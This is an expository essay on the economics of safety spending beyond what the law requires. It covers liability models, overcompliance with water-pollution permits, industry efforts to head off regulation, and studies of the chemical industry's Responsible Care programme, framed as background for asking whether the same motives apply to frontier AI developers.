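# Why firms invest in safety beyond what regulation requires, and whether those reasons hold for frontier AI

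## What counts as safety spending beyond the law?

Many firms whose work can injure people or damage their surroundings spend more on preventing harm than the law requires. Chemical plants put less waste into rivers than their permits allow, some timber companies leave standing trees they could legally fell, and banks hold more capital than regulators demand. Economists explain the extra spending mainly by self-interest: a firm may want to head off a stricter rule, win customers and staff, or raise its rivals' costs. Frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, largely decide for themselves how carefully to test their models, while competing hard with one another. To judge whether the same reasons hold for them, one first has to separate real extra effort from things that only look like it.

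### The legal floor

The legal floor is the level of safety that law and regulation require of a firm. Voluntary safety spending is any money, staff time or computing power the firm uses, or delay it accepts, for safety above that floor. Pollution control counts because it also protects people outside the firm.

Suppose a chemical plant's permit allows 30 milligrams of a pollutant per litre of wastewater, and the plant cuts it to 10. The cost of getting from 30 to 10 is voluntary spending. A timber company that must leave a 15-metre strip of trees beside a stream, but leaves 30 metres, also spends voluntarily, in the form of timber it could have sold. Banks can hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. If the rules require $8 of capital for every $100 of loans and a bank holds $11, the voluntary spending is the extra cost of raising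 the last $3 from shareholders instead of borrowing it.

Self-regulation is related to safety spending beyond the law but distinct from it, because a firm can adopt a rule that costs it nothing or spend heavily on safety without adopting any rule. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, use "regulation" only for restraints that government imposes and "self-regulation" for restraints that firms place on their own conduct, such as professional licensing or limits on advertising.

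### How much safety an ordinary firm buys

A firm can exceed the legal floor without any special motive. Let s be its safety spending, p(s) the probability of an accident, which falls as s rises, and D the damage an accident would do. The firm bears only a share λ of that damage, through liability payments, lost sales and the loss of its own assets. The rest is an externality, a harm that falls on outsiders and never enters the firm's accounts. The firm picks s to minimise

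s + λ·D·p(s).

Society as a whole bears all the damage, so the best level of spending for society is the one the firm would pick if λ were 1.

In this example, D = $1,000m and p(s) = 0.1·e^(−s/20), with s in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing has a 10 percent chance of an accident and an expected damage of $100m. Each further $20m of spending divides the chance by about 2.7. Spending one more million saves the firm 5λ·e^(−s/20) million in expected losses, so it stops when that saving falls to one million, at s = 20·ln(5λ). The table adds a legal floor of $10m.

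| Share of damage the firm bears (λ) | Spending with no law | Spending with a $10m floor | Accident probability under the floor | Spending plus expected damage to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (society's optimum) | $32.2m | $32.2m | 2.0% | $52.2m |
| 40% | $13.9m | $13.9m | 5.0% | $63.9m |
| 20% | $0 | $10.0m | 6.1% | $70.7m |

The firm in the middle row spends $3.9m more than the law requires out of self-interest, because it would bear 40 percent of the damage. It still spends $18.3m less than the social optimum. Any firm that bears more than about a third of the damage will exceed this legal minimum, so going beyond the law is weak evidence that a firm is doing enough. The firm in the bottom row would save exactly $1m from its first $1m of safety spending and less from each further million, so it spends nothing on safety unless the law requires it.

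The model comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that λ can fall below 1 because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, and an electric utility with assets of $100m may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk minimises the cost of care plus the accident probability times its own assets, so λ is assets divided by damage. Firms with few enough assets take no care, and above that point care rises with wealth. Insurance only partly solves this. Shavell showed that a firm indifferent to risk will not buy cover for losses it would never have to pay, and that a risk-averse firm that does buy cover takes the right amount of care only if the insurer can observe its precautions.

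Under strict liability a firm pays for every accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell found that the sharper incentive under negligence induces efficient care even from some firms whose assets fall short of the damage. Due care is then part of the legal minimum, so a firm that does more than its permit requires because it fears a negligence suit may only be doing what the law as a whole requires. Firms that cannot cover the damage generally take too little care, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that they can, under certain conditions, take too much. It argues that this cannot happen where precaution reduces only the size of the harm and not its probability.

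### Overcompliance with dull causes

Much apparently voluntary effort has causes that are neither generous nor strategic, and the best evidence comes from American water pollution. Clean Water Act permits cap each plant's discharges, which the plants report monthly. A common measure is biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), the oxygen that organic waste uses up as it decays in water. A paper by Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz in the Environmental Law Institute's workshop proceedings, *Beyond Compliance* (2001), compared discharges with permits at about 2,500 plants between 1992 and 1999. The average plant discharged 40 percent of what it was allowed, and the 96 chemical plants averaged 31 percent. Loose limits do not explain this, because staying below them was expensive. McClelland and Horowitz found that paper mills emitted only half of their permitted BOD in 1992, at a cost of roughly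 $13,000 for the last ton removed. The wish to please customers cannot explain most of it either, since nearly nine in ten plants in the larger sample treated sewage, and public utilities ran the great majority.

Part of the gap is a safety margin. Treatment plants rely on microorganisms that respond to temperature, acidity and the mix of waste, so discharges vary from month to month. An operator who aimed at the limit would break it about half the time. Operators therefore aim lower, and those with the most variable discharges should aim lowest. *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* (Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, 2006) found that they do, and that plants still overcomplied after accounting for the margin. In an earlier workshop version, the pattern was strong among the 952 treatment plants with a limit of 30 milligrams per litre but absent among the 239 with a limit of 20.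 *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz, 2001) estimated that without randomness plants would still discharge only about 60 percent of the permitted level. The actual average was 40 percent, so the safety margin would account for about a third of the gap. Horowitz attributed the rest mainly to pressure from local communities, especially wealthy ones, and perhaps to managers who cannot tell from noisy readings how far below the limit they are.

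A plant may also overcomply because of the equipment it buys. If it needs to remove 70 percent of a pollutant, the smallest suitable unit may remove 90 percent, or it may buy a larger unit because it expects a tighter limit later. This is plausible, but Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz found little sign of it in the records, where most plants improved gradually and few improved suddenly. Some treatment processes also remove several pollutants at once, so a plant struggling to meet its limit on one will overcomply on another without meaning to.

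In other cases safety is a by-product of saving money. Mark Sharfman, a management researcher at the same Environmental Law Institute workshop, described how the oil company Conoco fitted 16 natural gas wells with a vapour recovery system that cut their emissions to almost nothing. The system cost $560,000. It saved $60,000 a year in gas that would otherwise have escaped, and more than $2m in compliance costs because the wells no longer needed air permits. The gas savings alone would have taken over nine years to cover the cost, so although the project went far beyond the emission limits, it was profitable mostly because those limits existed.

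Enforcement against other firms has a similar effect. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) followed 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states over 14 years. Regulators issued only 39 relevant fines in that time, averaging about $32,700. Yet in the year after a fine, the other mills in the same state cut their BOD discharges by about 6 percent and their suspended solids by about 8 percent. Mills already far below their limits also made cuts, though generally smaller ones than mills closer to their limits. The effect nearly disappeared when Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines across mills as a check. Their earlier study (2005) found that one fine reduced a state's violation rate by about two-thirds the following year.

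A mill that already complies reacts to a neighbour's fine because its own discharges fluctuate and can exceed the limit. Mills that usually discharged less than half their BOD limit still accounted for about half of all BOD violations. A fine shows that the regulator will enforce the limit, which makes a wider margin worth paying for. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to ordinary economic incentives rather than altruism, though they explain only the variation in overcompliance, not why average discharges are so low. If they are right, some spending beyond what the law requires depends on enforcement of the law, and would shrink if inspectors stopped issuing fines.

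All this makes motives hard to infer from emission figures. A mill discharging 40 percent of its limit may be guarding against a bad month, running an oversized treatment unit, cleaning up one pollutant for the sake of another, placating its neighbours or trying to persuade legislators that they need not act. Timing is only a limited guide, because a state that begins to fine mills may also be about to tighten their permits, and a mill that responds could be worried about either. A pattern that only one motive would produce is more useful. For BOD, Shimshack and Ward found a larger response to fines at mills whose erratic discharges put them at greater risk of a violation, which fits fear of fines much better than it fits a public relations campaign. In one of Sharfman's cases, DuPont put 25 percent recycled plastic into the Tyvek it sold for envelopes, because Federal Express and the US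 Postal Service wanted it, but none into the Tyvek it sold for house construction and protective clothing, where customers had not asked. Recycled content is hardly a safety measure, but the contrast leaves little doubt that DuPont was responding to its customers.

### Strategy and conviction

Strategic spending is spending beyond what the law requires that a firm expects to recoup through other people's reactions. Economists focus on three. Legislators may drop a stricter rule if the industry has already acted. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 1995 report that six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives trading in the hope of heading off regulation. Customers, staff or investors may prefer a firm whose visible and costly precautions persuade them that it is careful, which economists call signalling. And a firm that can meet a demanding standard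 cheaply may gain if the standard becomes general and costs its competitors more to meet, which they call raising rivals' costs.

In the model, if the firm that bears 40 percent of the damage also earns 30 cents in such benefits on every extra dollar of safety spending, its best choice rises from $13.9m to $21.0m. Raising it to $32.2m would take a benefit of 60 cents on the dollar, which is the share of the damage that the firm does not bear. In general, strategic motives close the gap only if the firm's benefit from the last dollar spent equals the harm to outsiders which that dollar prevents.

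Conviction is a fourth motive. Owners or founders may care about the people their firm could hurt and accept lower profits to protect them. Such a firm behaves as if its λ were higher than it is, and from outside it may look the same as a firm that spends strategically, until the strategic reward disappears. A firm that spent to stop a law has no further reason to spend once the law has passed or is no longer likely, but a founder with convictions still does, for as long as the firm can afford it.

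Competition limits how long a firm can spend more on safety than is profitable. Suppose two firms make the same product and each bears 40 percent of the damage from an accident. One spends $13.9m on safety, while the founder of the other insists on spending the socially optimal $32.2m. Even after counting the accidents it avoids, the founder's firm has expected costs about $6.3m higher. If customers cannot see the difference or do not care, it cannot charge a higher price, so the money comes out of profit. It then has less to invest and grows more slowly, or a buyer takes it over and cuts the safety budget. A founder with voting control, patient investors or a product nobody else can match may keep this up for years, but an owner without such protection will struggle to.

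The pressure can lead firms to cut even profitable safety spending. In the example, spending $13.9m instead of the $10m floor leaves a firm only $0.4m better off on average, counting rare disasters. In about 94 years out of 100, a firm at the floor has no accident and finishes $3.9m ahead of its more careful competitor, so managers judged on this year's results have a reason to cut the extra spending.

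## Can a firm keep regulators away by acting first?

A firm that tries to head off regulation gives up something now so that legislators will not take more later. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) gives the example of JUUL, an e-cigarette company that restricted sales of its sweet and fruity flavours in the hope of avoiding a ban on all flavoured products or on all sales in shops. Economists usually explain why this can work by pointing out that a campaign for a new law is expensive, and a concession can leave campaigners too little to gain from one. Otherwise, campaigners who want a full ban would have little reason to settle for a partial one, and the concession would make the company look willing to give more under pressure.

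### What campaigners gain from organising

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000; details also in a 1998 working paper of the same title) turns that answer into a three-stage model of pollution. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut beyond what the law requires, which economists call voluntary abatement. They cannot undo the choice later, because they have built it into their production process or, for example, sold an environmental group the legal right to dictate how they log a forest. Second, citizens, who buy the product and also suffer from the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. Organising costs money before any lobbying starts, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, work out which remedies would help and agree on a strategy. If they organise, they and the firms lobby against each other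 and the government sets a mandatory level of abatement. Third, the firms produce and sell under whatever rules now apply.

Much of this survives in a simpler example. Suppose citizens value each unit of abatement at 1, a law would require 60 units, and organising costs 15. If the firms do nothing, a campaign brings citizens 60 − 15 = 45, so they organise. If the firms have already abated 20 units, the law would add only 40 and the campaign is worth 25. At 45 voluntary units the law would add 15, which is exactly what the campaign costs, and citizens may as well stay at home. Writing M for what the law would require and k for the cost of organising, the firms need

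V = M − k

units of voluntary abatement to prevent a campaign. They escape the last 15 units and whatever they would have spent on lobbying.

If organising costs 30, 30 units of voluntary abatement are enough to prevent a campaign. If it costs 60 or more, nobody would campaign even against an industry that did nothing, so the firms do nothing. A firm with this motive therefore does least where the people it harms find it hardest to organise. Making campaigns cheaper raises voluntary effort only up to a point, because in the full model citizens who can organise very cheaply may demand so much that firms prefer to skip voluntary abatement and fight the law.

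In the simple example, citizens get 45 whether they campaign or stay at home, and the firms keep the whole saving. In the full model, the law is not fixed at 60. Firms that have already cut pollution lobby harder against further cuts, because those cost them more, and citizens lobby less, because the remaining pollution bothers them less. The mandatory part therefore shrinks as voluntary abatement grows, but Maxwell and colleagues show that under a certain condition it shrinks by less than one unit for each voluntary unit. Suppose it shrinks by 0.9. If citizens campaigned after the firms had done V voluntary units, total abatement would be 60 + 0.1V, which leaves citizens with 45 + 0.1V after the cost of campaigning. The firms must therefore do 50 to keep them at home. Citizens get 50 instead of the 45 they would have netted by fighting an industry that had done nothing, and the firms do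 50 instead of 60. Both sides are better off because nobody pays for a political fight.

The condition is that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is, and Maxwell and colleagues do not claim that this always holds. Their comparison also favours voluntary abatement, because it uses the result of a lobbying contest as the benchmark. In their model, that contest already produces less abatement than would be best for society, since each citizen leaves the lobbying to others and there are more citizens than firms. When organising is very expensive, voluntary abatement can fall far short of even that benchmark. With k = 50 in the simple example, the firms abate 10 units where a law would have required 60, and citizens lose nothing only because the cost of a campaign would have cancelled out the benefit of the extra 50. The model leaves out people who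 suffer from the pollution but have no say in that country's politics, and they would certainly prefer the 60 units.

### A test on toxic chemicals

To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues used American data on 17 toxic chemicals that no regulation limited at the time. A 1986 law required manufacturers to report their releases, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. If the model is right, releases relative to output should have been lowest in the states where firms had most reason to fear new rules.

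Nobody can observe that fear directly, so Maxwell and colleagues measured it by each state's membership, per thousand residents, of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members care about pollution and already have an organisation, which makes a campaign easier to start. Pollution may influence who joins or where such people live, so the researchers first predicted each state's membership from traits such as education and voting, then used the prediction to explain releases per dollar of factory shipments.

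Each extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, about 5 percent of the average rate of 0.357. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand and the highest figure in the data was 8.2, a gap that corresponds to releases roughly 30 percent lower. The effect is financially significant for a chemical plant, but it is smaller than the general decline over time. The release rate fell by 0.033 each year, nearly twice the difference associated with an extra member. Maxwell and colleagues attribute part of that decline to the reporting law, which made it easier for citizens to find out what factories released. They could not test this because nobody had collected the figures before 1987.

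Membership in conservation groups is also a loose measure of regulatory threat. These groups sue companies, embarrass them and turn customers against them, and any of these could make a plant manager cut releases even if no regulation were likely. The estimate controls for the total value of shipments from seven industries but not for the mix among them, so states with many members may have had cleaner kinds of factory. Maxwell and colleagues also cite a study in which the stock value of reporting firms fell by $4.1m on the day emissions figures were first published, and another in which the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their peers. This evidence is also a loose measure of regulatory threat, because investors who feared regulation might equally have feared lawsuits.

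The federal evidence points more directly to government pressure. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked firms to voluntarily cut releases of the same 17 chemicals. It offered good publicity and some technical help, and imposed no penalties. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other reported chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that firms may have taken the list as a sign of which chemicals would be regulated next. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* reports that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly.

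Montana was the only state whose release rate did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising remained too difficult there, and point to Anaconda Copper's hold on the state's politics in the first half of the twentieth century. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and covers only one state.

### Do people want less regulation after firms act?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Respondents read a short argument for a strict rule and another against it, then gave their view of the rule. On bluefin tuna, for instance, they read that stocks were very low and that a ban on sales would eliminate jobs in fishing and restaurants. They then considered the same ban supposing that every tuna company had voluntarily agreed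 to stay out of part of the fish's waters, and again supposing that only half had. The questions appear in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018).

The voluntary step came in a shallow and a deep version on each of six issues.

| Strict rule | Shallow voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on bluefin tuna sales | No fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | No fishing in 40% |
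| 60 miles per gallon for all new cars by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban on genetically modified foods | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Ban on neonicotinoid insecticides | Free training for farmers in safe use | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
| Ban on plastic food and drink containers | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban on wind turbines where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

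Malhotra and colleagues based the levels on existing law and the practices of the better companies. Some of the shallow steps were very small. For example, existing rules already required cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, so a promise of 40 for every car was only a modest advance.

Some of the activists came from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, which invited a random sample of its members, donors and email subscribers; 2,374 of them completed the survey in late 2013. The others had signed an online petition for action on climate change. The researchers emailed 10,710 signatories, and about 16 percent clicked through to the survey. They also surveyed two samples of government officials and one of the general public.

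In all three groups, relatively modest voluntary programmes reduced support for the strict rule, especially when every company in the industry took part. The shift among activists is striking, since they gave money to a conservation group or had recently asked Congress to act on climate change.

Respondents were asked to suppose that the companies had taken the steps, so they did not have to judge whether the companies would keep their word. Real campaigners do have to judge this, and many have learned to doubt such promises. People who answer nearly the same question twice in a row may also take the second version as a hint that their answer should change, though the researchers did test for this effect.

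In Maxwell and colleagues' model, citizens still want the law but find it too expensive to fight for. The experiments also support a slightly different mechanism. Survey respondents faced no such expense, yet their support fell, presumably because a rule that would now achieve less no longer seemed worth the lost jobs or higher prices. If so, a voluntary step can help a firm even when its opponents are already well organised.

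### Leaving it to the others

Action by a whole industry persuades people most, but it is also the hardest for firms to arrange, because if some firms do enough to prevent an industry-wide law, the rest avoid it without contributing.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms do not meet that target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and keep $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each keeps $96. But if one firm cuts to 6 alone, the target is still met, and that firm keeps $84 while the other still emits 10 units and keeps $100.

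So each firm would like the other to do the work, but would do it alone if it had to, because $84 is better than $64. Dawson and Segerson conclude that one firm will make the whole cut and the other will free-ride. The voluntary approach still succeeds, but it wastes money because one deep cut costs more than two shallow ones. They find the same pattern in larger industries, where some firms meet the target and the rest free-ride.

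Free-riding is a bigger problem when the target is demanding. With a target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would have to cut to 2 units and would keep $36, the same as under the tax, so it is also possible that neither firm acts. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, where the firms act alike, each shirks a little instead, and a firm does its share only if that share determines whether citizens campaign. Firms that coordinate can therefore head off a law when firms acting separately cannot. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let rivals agree on pollution limits. Trade associations are the obvious place to do this, as the chemical industry did with its Responsible Care programme.

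Maxwell and colleagues think the theory leaves open whether industries with few firms are better at keeping regulators away by acting first, because the number of firms also affects how strict a law would be. They cite research on the EPA's programme that found voluntary cuts more likely in industries with many competitors.

### When acting first backfires

A firm can discourage the efforts of regulators as well as campaigners. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who must gather evidence and argue the case to get a pollution limit through the legislature. The more the firm has already cleaned up, the less the regulator would gain from the limit, so the regulator puts in less effort and the law is less likely to pass.

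Fleckinger and Glachant find that society gains from the firm's early effort if the regulator can only legislate, but loses if the regulator can also negotiate a voluntary agreement. It loses because the regulator's bargaining power comes from the threat of a law, and the firm cuts pollution just enough before the talks to weaken that threat. This effect disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not its chance of passing. In an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, self-regulation raises welfare, but there an agreement comes only after a law has failed and carries a subsidy. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models activists, firms and a regulator over time, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

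Acting first can leave a firm worse off if it shows regulators that abatement is affordable. The models above assume that everyone knows what abatement costs, but regulators often depend on the industry for that information, and an industry that opposes a rule has an incentive to call it ruinous. A plant that installs the equipment and stays profitable weakens that claim. Suppose that in the simple example this persuades legislators that 80 units are affordable instead of 60. The firms then need 80 − 15 = 65 voluntary units to prevent a campaign, which is more than the 60 the law would have required if they had done nothing.

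Maxwell and colleagues point out that some technologies can only clean up pollution to a certain level, so a stricter rule would force the firm to scrap them. A firm that has already bought such equipment can truthfully argue that going further would be very expensive, which makes its early action more likely to prevent regulation.

### How likely the law has to be

All of this assumes that a law would come if nobody prevented it. Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while the legislature may or may not act, in the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). With a single firm, the two sides can always find a deal that suits both, but how much abatement it requires depends on the chance of a law. A more likely law generally means more abatement, and if it is likely enough the deal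 can reach the level that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed. If every unit of abatement costs the same and the firm sees a one-in-five chance of a law requiring 60 units, it will agree to at most 12. With several firms, free-riding makes a deal less likely.

The same holds when a firm acts on its own. In Lyon and Maxwell (2004), *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, campaigners pay the cost k for certain but get the law only with probability π, so the voluntary abatement that keeps them at home is

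V = M − k/π.

With M = 60 and k = 15, the firms need 45 units if the law is sure to pass and 30 if it has a 50 percent chance. They need none if the chance is 25 percent, because a campaign would then only break even.

This is the most the firms would need to do, and they may prefer to do nothing and risk regulation. Suppose the industry's cost is the square of the units it abates, so that 60 units cost 3,600, and that organising costs campaigners 6 instead of 15.

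| Chance that the law passes | Units needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of acting first | Expected cost of waiting | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since nobody would campaign |
| 15% | 20 | 400 | 540 | Abates 20 units |
| 50% | 48 | 2,304 | 1,800 | Nothing, and risks the law |
| 90% | 53 | 2,844 | 3,240 | Abates 53 units |

An industry can prevent regulation with little effort when the threat is weak, and it finds prevention worthwhile when regulation is nearly certain, but in between it risks being regulated. Lyon and Maxwell use this to question the common view that only a strong threat gets firms to act. It could explain why 28 companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 4 percent by 2006, although the Bush administration had flatly rejected mandatory cuts. Firms that do not know how easily their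 opponents can organise may also do more than necessary, to deter even the best-organised group. That makes sense mainly when a bill would probably pass and the firms' estimates of how easily opponents can organise fall within a narrow range.

So a threat of regulation can be credible even if regulation is unlikely. But the probability must be high enough that somebody would campaign for it, and below that level this motive gives a firm no reason to spend on safety. In the table the threshold is 10 percent, where a campaign costing 6 has an expected gain of 6.

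Whether a firm's safety measures outlast the threat of regulation depends on what the firm bought. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary abatement is irreversible, since citizens would be foolish to hold off pressing for regulation because of a promise the firm could drop the next year. A filter installed in response to a bill may well keep running after the bill fails, at least where it is cheap to run. Inspectors' salaries and extra weeks of testing must be renewed in every budget, so the firm can cut them as soon as the threat passes.

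## What happened when the chemical industry policed itself?

Chemical companies tried to limit free-riding through their trade associations, which in the 1980s created a programme of shared safety rules called Responsible Care. Economists have since compared its members with other chemical firms, so there is evidence on whether the programme improved safety.

### One firm's accident, every firm's reputation

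The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's *Responsible Care* (2004) traces it to a series of accidents that turned the public against the industry, beginning with an explosion at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, in 1976. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association responded in 1979 with a one-page statement of good intentions. A dozen members signed it in 1983, but several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it to decide whether a firm had been careful enough. Then in December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked 40 tons of poisonous gas. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash (2019), in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*, put the immediate deaths at 3,800 or more. The Canadian association made the statement a condition of membership, and its American counterpart, the Chemical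 Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version at the end of the decade. The programme has since reached 67 countries, by Holtmaat and colleagues' count.

Firms that had never had a serious accident also joined the industry's effort to police itself, because the public did not tell them apart from firms that had. In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured what people thought of it at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself. Those further away judged Dow by what they thought of the chemical industry, so its good record did little to help it there. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

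Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, suggests one reason the public thinks poorly of chemical makers. They mostly sell to other manufacturers, so people hear about their accidents but rarely notice their products. Drug companies also make chemicals that kill people through side effects, but patients feel the benefits and think better of the companies. Governments also tend to respond to one firm's accident with rules for all firms. After Bhopal, the US Congress passed the 1986 law that made manufacturers report their toxic releases. Holtmaat and colleagues point out that American utilities stopped building new nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

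An accident at one chemical firm damages the whole industry's standing, so each firm has a stake in its competitors' safety, though usually too small a one. Suppose an accident costs the industry $300m in lost standing, which falls on firms in proportion to their size. A firm with a tenth of the industry loses $30m from its own accident and its rivals lose the other $270m, but it will count only its own $30m when deciding how much to spend on prevention. A firm with 1 percent of the industry will count only $3m. Large firms therefore have the most reason to organise a safety programme, and small firms have the most reason to leave the work to them. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that American firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's programme, in 1990 if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or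 brands that business students recognised.

The industry's reputation seems to have become less fragile. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one American chemical firm's accidents did to the others grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. That could mean plants had become safer, or only that outsiders had become more trusting.

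### Codes without penalties

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They specified the procedures firms should have but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox note that a firm could have met this by using less paper in its offices.

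Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, with no outside check required. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled any, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Instead it relied on embarrassment, an approach a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Executives met regularly to compare progress, and the association contacted slow firms to offer help.

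Defenders of the programme thought this could work because chief executives who have to explain poor results to their peers may well act on them, and because firms at such meetings also learn cheap ways to improve. Sceptics expected firms to join for the reputation and skip the work. An early test supported the sceptics. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. About 110 responded, and fewer than 20 of those answered every question.

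### Members polluted more

King and Lenox compared members and non-members using the chemical releases that 3,606 American plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far above or below that estimate it was.

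Members of the programme started out polluting more than other firms of their size and type, and they improved more slowly. Total toxicity-weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half, and the industry improved faster after 1990 than before. But members improved no faster than before the programme, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards the firms outside it.

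The evidence that members improved more slowly is not conclusive. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this check relied on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement.

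A larger problem is that firms chose whether to belong. If firms that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, members would look bad even if the programme worked. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this with instruments, which are factors that affect a plant's pollution only by influencing whether its firm belongs. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow may then find it cheaper to meet the programme's requirements and join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Comparing plants whose membership differs for reasons like this removes much of the effect of firms' own choices.

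An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants and found no reduction in members' pollution relative to their size. The final version (2013) covered 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-member plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

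The method assumes that a firm that cleans up one plant does not use the better technology at its others. If it does, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner for reasons unrelated to the programme, which would make membership look more effective than it was. The finding that members polluted more would still hold. But the estimates varied between versions of the study, so the 16 percent figure is less certain than the conclusion that the programme did not cut pollution.

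King and Lenox offer the most plausible explanation of why a safety programme would go with more pollution. In their account, membership in Responsible Care made a firm harder to single out as a bad performer and let it present itself as following normal practice if somebody sued. Members may also have attracted less official attention. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned safety inspections than other chemical plants, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so inspectors were apparently giving members credit simply for belonging.

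### Accidents may have been different

The record on accidents looks better, at least for the early years. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same period, 1988 to 2001, and counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members also tended to run different kinds of plant.

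Because firms chose whether to join, the researchers looked at how much of each firm's toxic releases the Clean Air Act already required it to cut. A firm with a large share would have to do much of the programme's pollution work anyway, so joining cost it little. There is no obvious reason why that share should affect accidents. They estimated that members had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 4.31 had there been no programme, a fall of 69 percent. At about $26m of property damage per accident, that would save the 1,037 member plants around $800m a year. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about $180m a year.

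The fourfold difference between the two methods' estimates is one reason for caution. The larger estimate is also significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. In addition, two of the model's predictions cannot both be right. It predicts that without the programme, members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants a year of the kinds that the codes address, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds.

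Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The early result may also have been partly luck. Their data cannot settle which explanation is right, since they contain only 150 accidents, about 55 of them at member plants. With so few, even a useful programme could easily fail to show a significant effect.

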